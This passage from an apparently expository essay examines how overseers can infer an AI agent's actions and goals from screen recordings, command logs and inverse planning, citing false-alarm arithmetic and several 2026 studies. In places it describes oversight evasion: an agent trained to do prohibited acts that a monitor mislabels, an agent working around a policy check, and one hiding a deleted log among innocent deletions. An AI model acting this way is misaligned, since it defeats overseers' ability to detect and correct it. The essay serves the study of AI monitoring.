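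An inverse dynamics model also misses actions that have no visible effect, such as copying a list of customers to the clipboard or trying to open a locked folder and getting no response. Failed attempts are particularly useful to an overseer because they show what the agent tried to do, but on video they can look just like the null action.

Except for attributing other people's changes to the agent, these errors all make an unusual agent look more like an ordinary user. Training could make the problem worse if developers rewarded an agent for avoiding an IDM's alarms. The agent could learn to do prohibited things in ways that the IDM mislabels, much as the video generator in *EVA* learned to exploit the IDM used to reward it.

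### Why most alarms would be false

An overseer could run an IDM on every session and raise an alarm whenever it infers a prohibited act, such as switching off a virus scanner. Suppose this act occurs once in 10,000 steps. The IDM detects 95% of the real cases and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of all other steps. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{act} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.005 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.019$$

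In a million steps, there are 100 prohibited acts, and the IDM flags 95 of them. It also raises about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. If the errors are independent, a session of 200 steps with no prohibited act has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

The table shows how the share of alarms that are correct depends on how rare the act is and on the false-alarm rate. The detection rate is 95% throughout.

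| How often the act occurs | 0.5% false alarms | 0.05% false alarms | 0.005% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 steps | 66% | 95% | 99% |
| Once in 1,000 steps | 16% | 66% | 95% |
| Once in 10,000 steps | 1.9% | 16% | 66% |

Detecting every real case would add only five correct alarms to the 95, so the false-alarm rate matters far more. Requiring a second monitor with the same error rates to agree would raise the share of alarms that are correct to 78%, provided the two monitors' errors were independent. Two IDMs that receive the same frames are unlikely to make independent errors.

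For many actions, 95% detection is also optimistic. Lu and colleagues' detector detected only 8% of the keypresses that weren't part of typing, such as shortcuts for deleting and copying. Published accuracy figures often omit the rates needed for this calculation. Pillai and colleagues point out that work on large IDMs often reports only overall accuracy.

Even separate scores for each type of action can be too coarse. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) tests whether models can infer a single desktop action from the screens before and after it. Because clicks make up 70.8% of its 1,550 examples, it averages the F1 scores of five types of action. But one type covers all shortcuts and special keys, so a good score for it wouldn't show that a model can distinguish Delete from a shortcut that saves a file.

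A low share of correct alarms matters less if a person checks each alarm. In the example, a reviewer would watch about 5,100 short clips instead of a million. At ten seconds each, that takes about 14 hours instead of 116 days. The alarms can direct the reviewer's attention, but an alarm isn't good evidence of misconduct until someone has checked it.

An investigation can start from a much higher prior probability. The company with the missing contract already knows that the file is gone. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent deleted it, then with the same error rates an alarm would be more than 99% likely to be correct. However, the 0.5% rate is an average over all innocent steps, most of which look nothing like a deletion. The relevant rate is how often the IDM infers "Delete" when a file disappears for some other reason. If the IDM infers "Delete" every time a file disappears,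 whatever the cause, the label is no evidence and the probability stays at 50%.

### Records made at the source

An AI agent's actions exist as data before they take effect, unlike the keypresses in most online videos. The software that carries out the agent's mouse movements and tool calls receives each action as a command and can save it. A log of these commands would distinguish Enter from Escape in the camera example and include a copy command that changed nothing on the screen.

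| Question | IDM applied to video | Log of the agent's commands | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which input? | The most probable action | The exact command, if the log is complete | A replay of the session |
| Who sent it? | Not addressed | The immediate sender, if the log identifies it | Records of delegation and approval |
| What did it cause? | Not addressed | Only if the log includes results | File-system and application records |
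| What was the aim? | Not addressed | Not addressed | Instructions, the agent's written reasoning, further tests |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between recording that an action occurred and recording enough to reconstruct it. If a log notes that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data it returned, an auditor can't determine what the agent looked up. The paper also proves that if a machine-checkable rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, no number of log entries can settle whether the agent complied. For example, a log with no field for approvals can't show whether an agent followed the rule "get approval before sending an email".

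The context of an action can matter as much as the action. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that sends an email after querying customer records. The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version, and that the agent then changed the text, tried again and got a person's approval. Without a record of these steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the email normally or worked around the check.

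Logs can also fail to show who was responsible. One agent may delegate a task to another, which uses a third-party tool to request data from an outside service. If the log contains only the second agent's request, an auditor cannot tell from it which agent delegated the task. Finally, an auditor needs to know that nobody has altered the log. Nian and colleagues recommend digital signatures and a chain of hashes, in which each entry contains a code computed from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches.

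These protections need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against a policy and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test set, but also blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

Aegis had the exact call, so those false positives are errors about whether a call was dangerous. Even a perfect log therefore doesn't remove the base-rate problem. If one call in 10,000 were an attack and Aegis stopped every attack, fewer than 1% of the calls it stopped would be attacks. But with a log, a reviewer could read the full command instead of guessing it from two frames.

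### Tracing an action to its source

Once an overseer knows what a language-model agent did, the agent's history may contain evidence of why. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a program can find that evidence. In one example, a customer-service agent cancels a flight reservation. An auditor might ask which policy led to the cancellation, or where the agent got the reservation number. The answers lie in different parts of the conversation, so the program receives the auditor's question along with the action and the history.

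The benchmark has 1,396 questions of four kinds: which policy an action was based on, where a detail came from, how a failure spread, and what led to unsafe behaviour. Each question has one correct source. The method uses three small open models, each of which compares the agent's real action with an alternative that leaves out the part in question, such as continuing without a reservation number. The method then measures how strongly each piece of the history affects each model's preference between the two actions, and gives extra weight to text that resembles the question. If the three models rank different sources first, another language model chooses among their top candidates.

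On 1,041 held-out questions, this method found the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large commercial models tested. Stronger models released since then may score higher. Even the best method was wrong on more than a third of the questions, although the test supplied the agent's actions exactly as recorded. An IDM could also infer the wrong action. If it were right 90% of the time and its errors were independent of errors about the source, the action and the source would both be correct only 58% of the time.

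Even a correct answer may not explain why the agent acted. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues warn that their method finds evidence in the visible history but does not establish what caused the action inside the model or who was responsible. The small models have no access to the agent's internal computation. They can find a policy that would justify cancelling a reservation, but the agent may have cancelled it for some other reason.

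### When inference still helps

Inference is most useful when there is no log. Software companies often lack one when a customer reports a bug with only a screen recording. *ViBR* (2026) uses models that process both images and text to reproduce bugs from such recordings. It describes an earlier system, V2S, that detects a user's taps from the touch indicators a phone can display and writes a script that replays them. Like the controller overlays in some game videos, these indicators appear even if an input does nothing. An overseer who controls the recording could likewise have the computer display every input on the screen.

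An overseer could also use an IDM to check a log they don't fully trust. Suppose the IDM's labels differ from 3% of log entries in sessions that the overseer knows to be sound. A session with 1,000 entries should have about 30 disagreements. If it has 120, either the log is incomplete or the session includes something unlike the IDM's training data, such as a new program. A logged keypress with no visible effect is common, but a menu that opens without any logged input suggests that the log is incomplete or that someone else was using the computer. This check is only worthwhile if the agent can't alter the video, so the recording needs the same protection as the log.

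Agents' written output can sometimes replace part of a missing log. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly changes how each agent chooses its words, to leave a statistical pattern that an auditor can later detect. In tests with four to six agents, it identified which agent had written each token 82% to 87% of the time. In a harder test with all agent names removed, it was right 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method works only if someone added the pattern in advance, and it identifies which agent wrote a text, not what the agent did with it. Nian and colleagues conclude that recovering missing information this way is "not a substitute for good logging".

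### From actions to goals

Inferring a goal from actions resembles inferring an action from frames. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, assume that people do it by reversing a model of planning. If a person knows how someone would act with each possible goal, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, environment})\; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

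In their model, an agent usually takes the shortest route to its goal but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of an action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}$, where $Q_g$ is higher for actions that lead to goal $g$ by a shorter route, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

In one experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals, A, B and C, and rated how likely it was to be heading for each. In some mazes, the wall in the middle had a gap that offered a short cut to B. If the dot went around the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest moves fitted both equally well, because it had not taken the short cut.

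The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings when it allowed the goal to change. A simple rule that considered only the dot's last move had a correlation of 0.96, because the two made similar predictions in most of the mazes. In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier point. The correlation was 0.95 for the model that allowed the goal to change and 0.57 for one that assumed a single fixed goal. An overseer also has to decide whether to assume a fixed goal, since an agent's aim late in a session may differ from its aim at the start.

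These correlations measure agreement with people's judgements, not whether the judgements were correct. The experimenters also told participants what the possible goals were. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum call the general problem ill-posed, because solving it requires strong prior knowledge about what agents might want.

Suppose an overseer uses this method to judge whether an agent deleted a log file to free disk space or to hide its tracks. Before examining the evidence, the overseer gives hiding a probability of 1 in 1,000. If an agent hiding something would delete this file 90% of the time, and one that needed space would delete it 30% of the time, the deletion raises the probability of hiding to only 0.3%. The evidence is stronger if the agent deleted only the lines that recorded its own commands and left much larger files alone. If an agent hiding something would do that 90% of the time,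 and one that needed space would do it once in 1,000 cases, the probability of hiding rises to 47%. Like the gap in the wall, the larger files were an easier route to the innocent goal that the agent did not take.

An IDM can make it harder to infer an agent's goals from its actions. Unusual details, such as a strange choice of lines to delete, are the best evidence about goals, and an IDM that falls back on common actions tends to remove them.

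### Why behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal

The disk-space example assumed that the agent was competent enough to free space in a sensible way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what happens without such an assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The observed policy is

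$$\pi = p(R)$$

An observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly still has to separate it into two unknowns. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The simplest such planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Another possibility is to reverse both parts. Define $-p$ as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

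An agent that competently pursues a goal behaves the same way in every environment as one that wants the opposite and always does what it wants least. An overseer therefore cannot tell them apart by collecting more recordings or by observing them in new environments.

Choosing the simplest explanation may not identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a few instructions, so simplicity barely favours the original pair over its opposite. The planner that ignores rewards is also very simple, because it doesn't need to separate what a person wants from the person's biases. They argue that a realistic account of human planning is more complicated, but they don't prove it.

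Even a perfectly rational agent's actions leave some ambiguity about its reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that an agent indifferent between all outcomes could rationally do anything, so indifference is compatible with every observation. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an observer can identify the reward if they can assume full rationality and choose which tasks the agent performs. The paper adds that researchers can relax some assumptions about rationality, but that the problem is impossible to solve in full generality.

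People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Someone who searches for flights, compares two and pays for one almost certainly wanted to fly somewhere. The theorem doesn't rule out such inferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how sensibly they act. They hope that a few of these, together with enough data, will be sufficient, and write that their result is "no reason for despair". *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how wrong such assumptions can be. For each standard model of how preferences lead to behaviour, it shows exactly how far real behaviour can depart from the model before the conclusions about preferences become faulty.

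Ordinary assumptions are probably good enough to establish that an agent was trying to book a flight, but they are less reliable for deciding whether a harmful act was deliberate. If a coding agent leaves a security hole in a program, it may have wanted a secure program and made a mistake, or it may have left the hole on purpose. Which explanation is more likely depends on how good the agent is at finding such holes, and AI agents can be expert at one task and poor at another that seems similar.

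An overseer can test that ability separately. If the agent finds nearly every hole of this kind in other programs, a simple mistake becomes a less likely explanation. The overseer can also consult evidence other than behaviour, such as the agent's instructions and written reasoning. Each step adds an assumption, for instance that the agent did its best in the test.

### How well can models infer intent from recorded actions?

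Researchers have measured how well models infer intent from actions on phones and websites, where "intent" usually means an everyday task. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses real data from 90 people who let a phone manufacturer log their actions and wrote a short statement of their intention when they switched apps. Models received written descriptions of the actions, divided them into tasks and stated the purpose of each. The researchers scored each stated purpose by how close its meaning was to the person's own statement, with 1 for a perfect match.

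General models scored between 0.11 and 0.32, and the best fine-tuned model scored 0.50. These scores are not percentages of correct answers. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do much better.

The fine-tuned models also seem to have relied heavily on habits. In a separate test, Yan and colleagues had models predict a person's next intention from the time, a profile and the person's previous intentions, without the actions that followed. The fine-tuned models scored 0.37 to 0.42, compared with 0.47 to 0.50 when they had the actions. The tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. But most of the people in the test data had also supplied training data, so the models could have learned their habits. An overseer who used such a model on an agent with different habits would have the same problem as with the player at the wall.

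*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) compared inferred intents with known tasks by breaking both into separate facts, such as "book a flight" and "the flight is on Friday". The best model, which summarised each action and then inferred the overall intent from the summaries, had an F1 score of 0.752 on websites. On phone apps the same method scored 0.630, partly because the recorded tasks were unreliable. On a sample of 100 phone examples, its score rose from 0.596 to 0.701 when experts' descriptions replaced the original ones.

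People don't fully agree either. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which different people's descriptions matched for only 80% of web sessions and 76% of phone sessions, and suggest that this may be a practical upper limit. Someone may pick a flight for its price or its departure time, and the clicks are the same in both cases. If someone sets out to delete all emails from a certain sender but finds none, the recording contains a search but no deletion, so it doesn't reveal the original goal.

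Models can also fill such gaps with invented details. Cohen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning encouraged this because the correct answers in the training data often contained facts missing from the summaries, so the model learned to add details sometimes. Removing those facts from the training answers raised precision from 0.756 to 0.814, but about 8% of the facts in the final model's answers were still invented. Of 20 examples checked, four had errors of this kind, such as a claim that the user had selected an item when they had not. In an investigation, an error like that could make an innocent session look like misconduct.

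Both studies gave the models recorded actions, so neither includes the errors an IDM would add. The people in them were also doing ordinary tasks and had little reason to disguise their goals. An agent with a hidden aim could choose actions that serve an innocent goal equally well, such as deleting an incriminating log along with every other old file on a full disk. Both explanations would then predict the same recording, so an overseer could only judge between them by the probabilities it had assigned beforehand.
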